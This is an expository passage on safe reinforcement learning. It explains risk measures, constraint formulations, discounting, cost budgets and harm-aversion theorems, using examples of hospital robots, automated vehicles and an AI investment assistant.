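An agent may also be unable to meet a limit on CVaR. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint on navigation tasks crowded with hazards. As the penalties rose, the agents earned almost no reward, yet the worst tenth of their episodes still far exceeded the budget. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the worst tenth within budget and still earned high rewards. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that controlling the worst episodes depends on whether an agent can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding, as it could in the running tasks. They present this as an association because no method succeeded on any of their navigation tasks.

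### Coherent risk measures

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four conditions that a sensible measure of financial risk should meet, and called measures that meet them *coherent*. Majumdar and Pavone apply these conditions to robots by imagining an agency that makes each robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot may cause. They treat the size of the deposit as the robot's risk, so the four conditions become rules for setting the deposit.

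1. *Monotonicity.* If one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit must be at least as large.
2. *Translation invariance.* If a robot is certain to cost an extra 100 dollars, its deposit rises by exactly 100 dollars.
3. *Positive homogeneity.* If every cost doubles, the deposit doubles, so switching to another currency makes no real difference.
4. *Subadditivity.* The deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.

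Majumdar and Pavone add two more conditions. When two robots' costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for the pair must equal the sum of their separate deposits, and any two robots with the same probabilities of the same costs must need the same deposit. Expected cost, worst-case cost and CVaR meet all six conditions.

They argue that a robot whose risk measure breaks these conditions can make choices that nobody would defend. One popular measure adds the variance of the cost to its mean. Suppose that under four equally likely disturbances, one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, while another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The second controller does worse under the first disturbance and the same under the other three. But because its costs vary less, its risk score is 3.44, lower than the first controller's 3.75, so the robot picks it, which violates monotonicity.

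Value at risk violates subadditivity. At the 1% level, a single robot running policy C needs no deposit. If twenty robots make one run each, the chance of at least one fracture is about 2%, so the group needs a deposit of 1,000. An agency that assessed the robots one at a time would collect nothing. With CVaR, the separate deposits total 2,000 and the joint deposit is about 1,020. In 2014, banking regulators replaced VaR with CVaR in their rules for market risk.

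The discount for pooling depends on the robots failing independently. If a fault in shared software made all twenty break a bone on the same run, the joint deposit would be the full 2,000. Koopman and Widen (2024) warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a defective update, or a power cut that turns off traffic signals, could cause many severe crashes at once in a self-driving fleet, which is unlikely with human drivers.

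The conditions suit deposits better than they suit injuries. Pooling reduces the money that an owner must set aside, but it doesn't make any patient safer. Majumdar and Pavone assume that all costs are in money, and Koopman and Widen think the usual combination of probability and severity works best where paying compensation is a morally acceptable remedy. Majumdar and Pavone also have doubts about subadditivity in low-level control. A humanoid robot that must keep its torso upright and its eyes on a target can't do the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what their separate risks would mean. They also show that a CVaR limit on a final cost can rule out a plan at the start even if the plan would look acceptable from every state the robot could reach next, which makes it difficult to set a limit over a whole run.

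### When people ignore small probabilities

All of these measures use probabilities as they are, but people often give them more or less weight. Beckers and colleagues imagine a manufacturer deciding whether its driverless cars should travel at the speed limit or at 80% of it. The chance of a fatal accident is 1 in 1,000,000 per trip at the limit and 1 in 2,000,000 at the lower speed. A quick trip has a utility of 1, a slower one 0.9 and a death −1,000,000.

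If the baseline is a quick, safe trip, driving slowly causes an expected harm of 0.1, all of it from lateness. Driving at the limit causes an expected harm of 0.5, because one trip in 2,000,000 ends in a death that the lower speed would have prevented. The slower car is therefore better, but most people in the example still prefer the faster one after hearing the figures.

*Probability weighting* accounts for this preference by replacing each probability $p$ with a weight $w(p)$ that reflects how people treat it. If they treat 1 in 2,000,000 as zero, the weighted harm is zero for the faster car but still 0.1 for the slower one. People can also err by giving a small probability too much weight. Beckers and colleagues recount that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001, presumably because they overweighted the chance of another attack, and that deaths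 rose as a result. A common explanation is that people neglect rare dangers they know from uneventful experience and overweight dangers that they read about or that occurred recently.

A designer can either copy these weights or correct them. *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (Heidari, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) reports that some policy experts think it foolish to base policy on misunderstandings, while others think the public's peace of mind is worth something even when the danger is imaginary. For a fleet of cars, the case for correcting the neglect of small risks is strong. One passenger may reasonably ignore a difference of 1 in 2,000,000 in the risk of death per trip, but over a billion trips it amounts to 500 deaths, and a cost function that copied the neglect would give the agent no reason to prevent them.

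However, preferring the faster car is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who assigned death a value of −100,000 instead of −1,000,000 would choose the speed limit without distorting any probability, because saving 0.1 on every trip would outweigh an expected loss of 0.05. We can't tell from the choice alone whether people misjudge the danger or value their time more than the model assumes. Asking them about 500 deaths in a billion trips, instead of the odds for a single trip, might help to separate the two explanations.

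### Adding up harm across people

Probability weighting also affects how people feel about spreading a risk. Heidari and colleagues consider one unit of harm that must fall on someone in a group of 100. Expected harm is 1 however the group shares the risk, but perceived harm, the sum of everyone's $w(p)$, depends on how the risk is shared. The figures below use a standard weighting formula, $w(p)=e^{-(-\ln p)^{0.65}}$.

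| Who shares the risk | Chance for each | Total perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 100% | 1.00 |
| Two people | 50% | 0.91 |
| Three people | 33% | 1.04 |
| All 100 people | 1% | 6.7 |

Under this formula, people treat a 1% chance as if it were nearly 7%, so a lottery among all 100 feels worst. The total is lowest when a few people share the risk and none of them is certain to suffer. Heidari and colleagues see a similar pattern in the US military draft. Men once spent ages 18 to 26 not knowing whether they would have to serve. A later system drafted 20-year-olds first, which raised some men's chances of being drafted and lowered others'.

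Heidari and colleagues offer this as an explanation of policy, not a recommendation. A hospital that treated it as a recommendation might route all of its robot's risky runs past the same two patients, which would be hard to justify to them.

Adding harms also causes trouble when they differ greatly in size. Beckers and colleagues discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who compares one premature death, five million moderate headaches, and a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of five million people. Norcross claims that most people think the death is worse than any number of headaches. The headaches seem worse than the small risk, since people will accept the small risk of driving to buy painkillers. But the small risk seems worse than the single death, since it would kill five people on average. These three judgements form a circle, so no single scale of harm can fit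 them.

Beckers and colleagues answer that people are judging two different small risks. People treat the danger of driving to a shop as zero because it is familiar, but they overweight the danger of poisonous gas in a city, which is Norcross's example of a small risk that seems worse than a death. This may well explain the judgements, but it doesn't tell a designer what to do, because five people die on average either way. If people are right to drive out for painkillers, one death must be less bad than a million headaches. If a designer ranks deaths strictly above headaches, as a rulebook can, an agent following that ranking would have to keep all five million people at home. In practice, most designers will have to accept some rate of exchange between serious and minor harms.

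### Shifting risk from one group to another

Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical case in which automated driving halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Invented figures for a region of a million people illustrate this case.

| Deaths per year | Before | With automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Among 900,000 people who mostly drive | 800 | 100 |
| Among 100,000 people who mostly walk | 200 | 400 |
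| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

The automated cars are a clear improvement if we simply add up the harm. Koopman and Widen still expect some stakeholders to object, and they quote another researcher, Goodall, who doubts that people would accept a vehicle that killed 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians. In the table, pedestrians face more danger while drivers benefit. The two extra conditions that Majumdar and Pavone propose don't help, because they depend only on the probabilities of the costs, not on who bears them.

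Beckers and colleagues suggest adding up everyone's harm and adding a penalty $\alpha$ if the average harm in some listed group exceeds the population average by more than $\beta$. In the table, the walkers' risk of death exceeds the average by 10 per 10,000 before the change and by 35 afterwards. If $\beta$ is 20 per 10,000, the penalty applies only to the automated cars, and it reverses the verdict only if $\alpha$ is greater than the harm of 500 deaths. The penalty protects only groups that someone has listed in advance.

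*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) proposes capping the risk of harm to a protected group at 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. Walkers in the table face 2.25 times the drivers' risk before the change and 36 times afterwards, so both columns exceed the cap. A designer can lower the ratio by making driving more dangerous, so the cap is safe to use only alongside a limit on total harm.

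A 2020 European Commission report, which Koopman and Widen cite, recommends that no category of road user should face more harm than before. A designer can write this as a separate limit on deaths for each group, here 200 for walkers and 800 for drivers. If the two columns were the only options, following this rule would mean refusing the automated cars, which would result in 500 more deaths a year. Koopman and Widen accept that avoiding such transfers of risk between groups may limit the technology's benefits. But designers can usually change the policy, for example by slowing the cars where many people walk, and so keep some of the reduction in deaths without adding to the walkers' risk.

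A count of incidents is not enough to tell whether a group bears more than its share of harm. Of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. Koopman and Widen find this concerning, but note that the district is one of the city's busiest for emergency calls, so a robotaxi there is more likely to meet a fire engine. Comparing incidents per emergency call would show whether the cars behave worse there, but not whether companies should be testing them in a district where any obstruction is more likely to delay help.

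### When nobody knows the probabilities

Decision theorists speak of *risk* when the probabilities are known and of *uncertainty* when they are unknown or only roughly known. Hansson (2006) points out in *Safe Design* that almost all real decisions involve uncertainty in this sense. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to the analysis, lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the calculations may be wrong.

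Suppose the analysis puts the chance of sinking at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the analysis is badly mistaken and the true figure is one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original figure and comes almost entirely from the possible mistake. Some decision theorists would say that ordinary probabilities handle this uncertainty well. Hansson doubts that a calculation can accurately correct for the possibility that it is wrong. The one in 1,000 here is a guess, but even a rough guess is enough to show that the need for lifeboats should be reconsidered.

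Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sort 24 safety practices into four groups: designs that remove a hazard, reserves of strength, systems that fail safely, and procedures such as audits and training. They argue that the difference between risk and uncertainty helps to explain these practices. Varshney and Alemzadeh apply the idea to machine learning, defining safety as minimising both the risk of harm and the *epistemic uncertainty* about it, which is uncertainty that more knowledge could in principle remove. The requirement to reduce uncertainty applies only to outcomes severe enough to count as harmful, so designers need not investigate every possible minor problem.

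For the hospital robot, uncertainty about fractures matters more than anything in the table. If A caused no fractures in a trial of 1,000 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about three per 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence limit). That would add 3 to its expected severity, 75 times the 0.040 that the hospital measured. To bring the possible contribution from fractures below B's 0.025, the hospital would need about 120,000 runs without one. It could instead build a robot too light and slow to break a bone, and would then depend much less on estimating how often collisions happen.

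Coherent risk measures offer some protection against wrong probabilities. Each of them is equal to the highest expected cost over some set $\mathcal P$ of probability distributions:

$$\rho(Z)=\max_{p\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_p[Z].$$

For CVaR at 1%, the set contains every distribution in which no outcome is more than 100 times as likely as the designer estimated. C's fracture can then have a probability of up to 10%, and multiplying that by its severity of 1,000 gives the CVaR of 100. But if the designer's estimate for fractures is zero, as it would be for A after that trial, their probability is also zero in every distribution in the set.

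### Ratings and risk matrices

Engineers who lack reliable probabilities often use ratings. Under the car standard ISO 26262, they rate each hazard for *severity* from 1 to 3, for *exposure* (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters) from 1 to 4, and for *controllability* (how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm) from 1 to 3. The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which sets how strict the development process must be. The standard's table in effect adds the ratings. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, the least strict level, and 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest.

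Koopman and Widen note that controllability is a problem for vehicles with nobody on board. A sudden loss of power might rate 1 for controllability if a driver could easily steer to the roadside, but it might rate 3 without a driver. If severity and exposure are both 3, the hazard then rises from ASIL A to ASIL C, although the fault is the same.

A *risk matrix* is a simpler grid of likelihood ranks against severity ranks. Users often multiply the likelihood rank by the severity rank to get a score. Suppose the hospital ranks brushes, knocks and fractures 1, 2 and 3 for severity. It ranks likelihood as 1 for anything that happens at most once in 1,000 runs, 2 for up to ten times and 3 for anything more frequent. A's brushes score 3 × 1 = 3, B's knocks score 2 × 2 = 4 and C's fracture scores 1 × 3 = 3. C ties with A and looks better than B, although its expected severity is 25 times A's and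 40 times B's.

Adding the ranks gives 4 for all three policies. Addition works only if each step up in rank multiplies the likelihood or severity by the same factor, because adding ranks then corresponds to multiplying likelihood by severity. Here a knock is ten times as bad as a brush, but a fracture is 100 times as bad as a knock. If the hospital gave fractures a severity rank of 4 to reflect this, C would score 5, the worst of the three.

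Better spacing would not restore the differences within each rank. B could cause ten knocks in 1,000 runs instead of two and keep the same score. That may not matter to an engineer who is only choosing which hazards to study first, but training an agent to lower the score would not teach it to avoid the eight extra knocks.

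## Setting the limit over a whole run

A cost function assigns a number to each step, but the designer still has to decide how to limit these costs over a whole run. In a common benchmark setting, an *episode* (one run from start to finish) lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step costs 1, and the average cost per episode must not exceed 25. Very different policies can meet this limit. Suppose policy P is unsafe for 25 steps in every episode, and these steps are equally likely to fall at any point. Suppose policy Q is safe throughout 39 episodes out of 40 and unsafe at every step of the fortieth. Both average 25 unsafe steps per episode, so both just meet the limit.

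Other limits distinguish the two policies. If at most 5% of episodes may contain any violation, Q passes because only 2.5% of its episodes do, while P fails because all of its episodes do. If every episode must stay within the limit of 25, P passes and Q fails. Which policy is better depends on what the cost measures. If it counts the steps on which a hospital robot moves slightly too fast, P is a nuisance, while Q loses control for a whole run once in 40. If it counts the steps the robot spends in the room of a patient who has refused it, P violates the refusal on every run and Q on only one in 40.

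Trained agents differ in similar ways. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods, A-Lag and Safe AD, on simulated tasks. On one task, A-Lag had the lower average cost but went over its budget more often. On another, A-Lag went over budget in 18% of episodes, by about 12 units each time, while Safe AD went over in 36%, by about 6 units. The average excess per episode was therefore about 2.2 units for both.

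A total also doesn't reflect the order of the steps. P's unsafe steps could come one at a time or in a single stretch, and a long stretch near a hazard may be much more dangerous. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) therefore proposes measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode and averaging it over episodes. P would score 25 if its unsafe steps came in a single stretch and 1 if they came one at a time. But Q would also score 25, because this measure is an average too.

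### Four groups of constraints

The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists seven ways to write the constraint. They fall into four groups: limits on the average total cost, limits on the chance of any violation, limits on the average cost of each step, and limits that must always hold. In the table, $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $\gamma$ the discount factor, $d$ the budget, $\delta$ the permitted chance of a violation and $\tau_t$ the threshold for a single step. The verdicts on P and Q assume no discounting.

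| What the limit covers | Formula | Example | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average total | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\big]\le d$ | 25 | Passes | Passes |
| Chance of any violation | $\Pr(c_t>0\text{ for some }t)\le\delta$ | 5% | Fails | Passes |
| Average cost of every step | $\mathbb{E}[c_t]\le\tau_t$ for every $t$ | 0.025 | Passes | Passes |
| Total, always | $\Pr\big(\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\le d\big)=1$ | 25 | Passes | Fails |
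| Every step, always | $\Pr(c_t\le\tau_t)=1$ for every $t$ | 0 | Fails | Fails |

The survey counts two of these rows twice because each has two versions. The average total can add up any cost, or it can count visits to a list of unsafe states. The threshold that every step must meet can stay fixed or change over time, as a speed limit does along a route. Wachi and colleagues note that limits that must always hold usually give more safety and less reward than limits on averages.

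### Turning one limit into another

A designer may want one kind of limit but have a training method that handles only another. One conversion rests on a simple inequality:

$$\Pr(\text{any unsafe step})\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

The inequality holds because every episode with a violation contains at least one unsafe step. A designer who wants violations in at most 5% of episodes can therefore train the agent with an undiscounted budget of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode. Wachi and colleagues call this a *conservative approximation* because every policy that meets the budget also meets the cap, but the budget rules out some policies that the cap would allow. Q is one of these, since it averages 25 unsafe steps per episode, 500 times the budget. A budget of 25 would allow Q, but the inequality would then show only that the probability of a violation is at most 25, which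 is true of any policy because no probability exceeds 1.

Training on the chance itself is possible but noisy, because each episode gives only one yes-or-no result for all its decisions. As a compromise, Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the episode into overlapping windows of consecutive steps and limit the average number of windows that contain a violation to $\delta$. A window of one step gives the conservative budget, and a window as long as the episode gives the cap. They prove that meeting this limit also satisfies the cap for every length in between. These intermediate lengths can be stricter than the budget, though, because an isolated unsafe step halfway through the episode falls in only one window of one step but in 500 windows of 500 steps. Their training procedure also adjusts the weight on safety according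 to the share of episodes without a violation, and they report a better balance of reward and safety than at either extreme.

Another conversion turns a limit on the total into a limit on each step by keeping track of the budget that remains, $\eta_t$:

$$\eta_0=d,\qquad \eta_{t+1}=\frac{\eta_t-c_t}{\gamma}.$$

The total stays within $d$ exactly when $c_t\le\eta_t$ at every step. Under this rule, Q would use up its budget in the first 25 steps of its fortieth episode and would have to behave safely for the other 975.

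That may come too late if the agent is already in trouble. A car that starts to skid with two units of its budget left may be unable to avoid using ten. The method in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore works out beforehand whether a given budget is enough to finish safely from a given state, and removes actions that would leave the agent with too little. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the remaining budget and time to set a threshold for each step, and replaces any action that exceeds it.

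Wachi and colleagues make the same conversion for averages, with the expected remaining budget as the threshold for each step. This threshold depends on how much the policy has already used, so the designer can't replace it with a fixed list of numbers. Suppose an episode has two steps, each unsafe step uses 1, and the average budget is 1. A policy that is unsafe only at the first step meets the budget, and so does one that is unsafe only at the second. Any fixed pair of thresholds that allows both also allows a policy that is unsafe at both steps and uses 2.

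### What discounting does to harm

With a discount factor of 0.99, harm at step 500 counts for 0.66% of its full weight ($0.99^{500}\approx0.0066$). P's 25 unsafe steps would have a discounted cost of about 22 if they all came at the start of the episode, but about 0.001 if they all came at the end.

A discounted budget of 25 can therefore allow behavior its designer would never accept. An agent that is safe for 138 steps and unsafe for the remaining 862 has a discounted cost of just under 25. Under the formula for the remaining budget, each safe step increases the budget by about 1%. After 138 safe steps it has grown from 25 to 100, which is enough for the agent to be unsafe at every later step, indefinitely.

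Discounting is common partly because it is convenient. The survey shows that when cost and reward share a discount factor, a program can merge them into a single value, as methods with an adjustable penalty do. There may also be good reasons to prefer earlier rewards, but a patient the robot injures at step 900 is hurt as badly as one it injures at step 9. The survey's formulas allow a separate discount factor for cost, which the designer can set to 1 for a fixed-length episode. If a method needs discounting, the designer should at least check the finished policy against the undiscounted total.

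### Encouraged, probable and guaranteed

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts constraints by how strictly the agent must meet them. In its formulas, $c_t\le0$ means that the agent meets the constraint at step $t$.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| I: encouraged | A penalty for breaking the rule, or a limit on the expected total, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t]\le d$ |
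| II: probable | $\Pr(c_t\le0)\ge p$ at every step |
| III: guaranteed | $c_t\le0$ at every step |

The usual budget limits the expected total over a whole run. It belongs to the lowest level of safety, even with a proof that the policy meets it, because it does not determine what happens at any particular step.

The middle level can also be misleading, since its probability applies to each step separately. If an agent keeps the rule with probability 99.9% at every step, and its violations are independent, about 63% of its 1,000-step episodes will contain a violation. The result depends heavily on how violations cluster. Q keeps the rule with probability 97.5% at every step, and 97.5% of its episodes are clean. An agent with the same probability at every step but independent violations would have about one clean episode in 100 billion. To be sure that 95% of episodes are clean however the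 violations cluster, a designer needs a probability of 99.995% at every step.

Brunke and colleagues stress that guarantees at the highest level of safety depend on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. They add that real systems often mix levels. A robot might have an absolute limit on what its motors can do and a softer limit on where it may go.

### Safety while learning and safety in use

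A limit can apply to the finished policy alone or to every policy the agent tries during training. Wachi and colleagues find that methods with a limit on the total typically encourage safety during training but aim to achieve it only at the end. Methods that limit every step are more often designed to keep the agent safe throughout training.

The difference matters a great deal on a real machine but little in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt. An ordinary training run in simulation might last 20 million steps, or 20,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. An agent that kept to a budget of 25 unsafe steps in every episode could still take 500,000 of them over the run. OpenAI gave the example of a car that should learn to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

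An agent can avoid the danger by training on recordings, but these may contain no violations to learn from. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses this case by giving the agent a description of the constraint along with the safe data, and aims to keep the total cost at zero.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead let the agent learn on the real machine while keeping every training episode within the budget. Their program draws several models of how the machine might behave, all consistent with the data so far, and accepts a policy only if it meets the budget in each one. As data accumulates, the models become more alike and the agent can try more. The guarantee requires at least one policy that would be safe under every model the designers initially consider plausible. It also applies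 to expected cost, so in principle the agent could behave like P or Q throughout its training.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can cap the chance of a collision during an episode. The paper proves that, with high probability, an agent that starts with a safe policy stays close to the limit throughout training. How close depends on the errors in the agent's estimates, which shrink as it makes more trial runs before each update. The proof requires more runs for policies with more adjustable values, and a neural network can have many thousands. Mestres and colleagues have run policies trained with the method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that these experiments did not meet all the proof's assumptions.

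### Where budgets come from

The limit of 25 goes back to the first Safety Gym experiments in 2019, where it appeared among the settings for the algorithms.

Other budgets have a physical basis. A budget for battery charge is what the battery holds, and a joint's manufacturer may know how much wear it can take. For injuries, a designer can calculate the budget from a tolerable risk. Suppose a hospital accepts one injury in a million runs, and one unsafe step in 10,000 leads to an injury. The budget is then 0.01 unsafe steps per run. A budget of 25 would mean one injury in every 400 runs. The one-in-10,000 figure is the weak point in this calculation, since it may be little more than a guess.

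Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept positive budgets for costs such as battery use but not for catastrophes, arguing that no amount of catastrophic failure is meaningfully "acceptable". If each unit of cost were an injury, a budget of 25 would permit 25 injuries per episode.

They also tested whether a looser limit brings more reward. When they raised the limit for ten existing methods from 0 to 15, the agents on the easier tasks became much less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly, but the agents were clearly less safe.

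The objection is convincing for violations that a machine can control, such as exceeding a speed limit near people. It is less convincing for injuries, which the designer of a hospital robot can't rule out entirely. Setting a very small positive limit on injuries makes clear how much risk the hospital is accepting.

### Training for zero violations

If the limit is zero, most of the differences between the constraints disappear, and P and Q both fail. Costs can't be negative, so the average total can be zero only if the chance of any violation is also zero.

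However, a limit of zero makes training harder. Because cost can't fall below zero, an adjustable penalty can only increase. Wagner and colleagues report that results depend heavily on the penalty's starting value.

When constrained policy optimization (CPO), another established method, can't find a policy that is close to the current one and within the limit, it tries only to reduce cost. The fastest way to do that may be to avoid a risky place. A robot that sometimes hits the wall in a corridor may stop entering the corridor, even though it could have learned to drive down it safely. Wagner and colleagues construct a small example in which CPO never finds the better policy.

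In their own method, SB-TRPO, each update has to achieve only a fraction $\beta$ of the largest reduction in cost available. If $J_c(\pi)$ is the current policy's expected cost and $c^*$ is the lowest cost that one update could reach, the new policy must satisfy

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \le\ J_c(\pi)-\beta\,\big(J_c(\pi)-c^*\big).$$

They set $\beta$ to 0.75, so every update leaves the agent some room to pursue reward. They prove that an idealised version of the method, with finitely many states and actions, approaches the lowest achievable cost and the highest reward available at that cost.

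The researchers compared SB-TRPO with the ten existing methods on seven simulated tasks, training each method five times for 20 million steps. The table gives results for two of the ten, CPO and FOCOPS, on four tasks. In each cell, the first figure is the share of episodes without a violation, and the second is the average reward, counting episodes with a violation as zero.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | FOCOPS |
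|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer with a speed limit | 98%; 48 | 99%; −3.8 | 88%; 15 |
| Car driving in a circle | 99%; 7.5 | 99%; 0.96 | 96%; 8.1 |
| Simple robot reaching goals | 68%; 1.6 | 86%; −1.3 | 34%; 2.2 |
| Car reaching goals | 66%; 1.4 | 82%; −0.73 | 27%; 1.6 |

SB-TRPO strikes a better balance than the other two, but on the goal tasks about a third of its episodes still contain a violation. The "hard constraint" is the method's target, and the trained policy isn't guaranteed to meet it. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the agent is in use.

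The simple robot's average cost on the goal task was 18, which is within the usual limit of 25. Since 68% of its episodes had zero cost, the others must have averaged about 56. The overall average doesn't show that the robot's violations, much like Q's, were concentrated in some episodes.

The designer still has to choose $\beta$. When the researchers varied it between 0.6 and 0.9, higher values gave more clean episodes and lower values gave more reward. In theory, every value below 1 eventually leads to the same result, but in a training run of limited length, $\beta$ affects how much unsafe behaviour remains.

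### Replacing the budget with survival

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, drop the budget in a different way. They treat each violation as a chance that the run ends there, at least for the purpose of counting reward. After a step with cost $c_t$, the run "survives" with probability $\alpha_t=e^{-\lambda c_t}$, where $\lambda$ sets how severe the penalty is. The agent maximises

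$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(\alpha_0\alpha_1\cdots\alpha_t)\,r_t\Big],$$

and the designer can require the probability of surviving to a randomly chosen end point to be at least some level $\rho$. The real machine carries on after a violation, but its later rewards count for less.

This suits a limit whose violation is a sign that something is going wrong, such as a walking robot landing too hard. The researchers tested it on three simulated human bodies, the largest with 90 muscles, and set limits on walking speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force of each footstep. On the largest body, the new method at its best matched human movement for 63% of the walking cycle, and an existing method for 65%. The new method reached its best result after 21 million training steps and the existing one after 90 million. The researchers did not impose a value of $\rho$ here, because the reward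 for walking with little effort already gave the agent a reason to survive.

A survival constraint ranks P and Q very differently from a budget. With $\lambda=0.2$, the value in the walking experiments, each unsafe step cuts the probability of survival by about 18%. P's chance of surviving a whole episode is then 0.7%, while Q's is 97.5%. For a given average cost, survival is lowest when every episode has the same cost, so this constraint favours policies that concentrate their violations in a few terrible episodes. Conditional value at risk, which is calculated from the worst episodes, would favour P. An episode with 1,000 unsafe steps also scores almost the same as one with 25, because the probability of survival is already close to zero after 25. Milosevic and colleagues prove more generally that the probability of survival can stay fixed while the total cost grows without limit.

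Milosevic and colleagues therefore keep cumulative budgets for quantities that add up, such as fuel or total exposure. Their tests on eight tasks with ordinary cost budgets support this. On one task, in which a car must press buttons, a version with a fixed $\lambda$ either exceeded the cost limit or earned very little reward. The method also does not forbid any action, however low the chance of survival. When an unsafe action must never happen, they recommend adding a mechanism that blocks such actions, or using that mechanism instead.

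## What a cost function leaves out

A limit on a whole run, however strict, applies only to the costs the designer's formula produces. The usual formula, $c(s,a)$, depends only on the current state and action. Two situations with the same state and action therefore have the same cost, even if one is harmful and the other is not. They might differ in what would have happened otherwise, in what the agent did an hour earlier, or in damage that nobody thought to measure.

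### Losses the agent caused and losses it didn't

In an example from Richens and colleagues, two treatments each save 80% of patients, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have recovered untreated. A designer who knows this could skip the causal model and assign a higher cost to a death after treatment 2 than to one after treatment 1. An agent trained on that cost would choose treatment 1, as doctors do.

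Suppose the disease then changes. Treatment 1 begins to kill some patients who would have recovered, while treatment 2 now kills only patients whom the disease would have killed anyway. Survival stays at 80% with both. The agent will still choose treatment 1, even though it is now the more harmful treatment, and retraining on new data won't change this because the survival rates and costs are the same as before.

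Richens and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They call an objective *factual* if it is the average of some function $J(a,x,y)$ of the action, the context and the outcome. An action is *strictly harmful* if some other action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. They have three results:

- An agent that maximises utility minus $\lambda$ times harm never picks a strictly harmful action, in any environment, as long as $\lambda$ is above zero.
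- For an agent that maximises the person's own utility, there is always some change in the environment after which a strictly harmful action is optimal.
- The same is true of every other factual objective, whatever function $J$ the designer picks.

The first result follows almost immediately, because an action with equal utility and less harm would have a higher score. The other two assume *outcome dependence*, which means that for any two of the actions involved, the best outcome of one is better for the person than the worst outcome of the other. This assumption fails for a patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated, but few people have that preference. The result about utility requires a baseline action and one alternative, while the result about every other objective requires a baseline and two. Richens and colleagues also assume that no hidden factor influences both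 the agent's choice and the outcome.

These theorems establish that a damaging change exists, but not how likely it is or how much harm would follow. A designer who learned of the change could also rewrite $J$, but outcome data may not show the need to, as with the treatments, where every survival rate stayed the same.

Risk aversion does not solve the problem either. In another of their examples, Alice has invested 80 dollars, and her return is normally distributed, with mean and standard deviation both 100 dollars. Her AI assistant has three options. It can multiply the investment by any number $K$ from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds 10 dollars to her return whatever the market does, or cancel the investment and give her back the 80 dollars.

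An assistant that maximises expected return sets $K$ to 20, so if Alice would otherwise have lost 100 dollars, she loses 2,000. A risk-averse assistant maximises the mean return minus $\beta$ times the variance of the return. The scores below follow from that formula.

| Option | Score if $\beta=0.002$ | Score if $\beta=0.004$ |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the investment by the best $K$ | 125 ($K=2.5$) | 62.5 ($K=1.25$) |
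| Make the 10-dollar trade | 90 | 70 |
| Cancel the investment | 80 | 80 |

With a small $\beta$ the assistant gambles more of Alice's money, and with a larger one it cancels her investment. No value of $\beta$ makes it choose the trade, although the trade leaves her 10 dollars better off in every case. The variance includes market swings that would have happened anyway, and the formula penalizes the assistant as if it had caused them. Conditional value at risk has the same defect. With the trade, the worst 5% of returns average about −96 dollars, so cancelling looks far safer.

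If the baseline is to leave the investment alone, the trade causes Alice no harm, while cancelling causes an expected harm of about 51 dollars because she misses any gains above 80 dollars. A harm-averse assistant therefore never cancels, but it isn't necessarily cautious. On these figures, it still multiplies her investment by 20 unless $\lambda$ is above about 12. The example also assumes that Alice cares only about how much money she ends up with on average. If she hated uncertainty, she might prefer to get her 80 dollars back.

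Richens and colleagues tried harm aversion on real trial data for aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Their model predicts how much each daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms, and the baseline is no drug. The dose with the greatest average effect is 19.3 mg, and with a harm aversion of 100 the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Harm rises steeply near the most effective dose, so a small reduction goes a long way. Giving up 0.2% of the effect halves the expected harm, and giving up 2% removes 90% of it. ("Harm" here means only that the patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug. Side effects such as weight gain don't count.)

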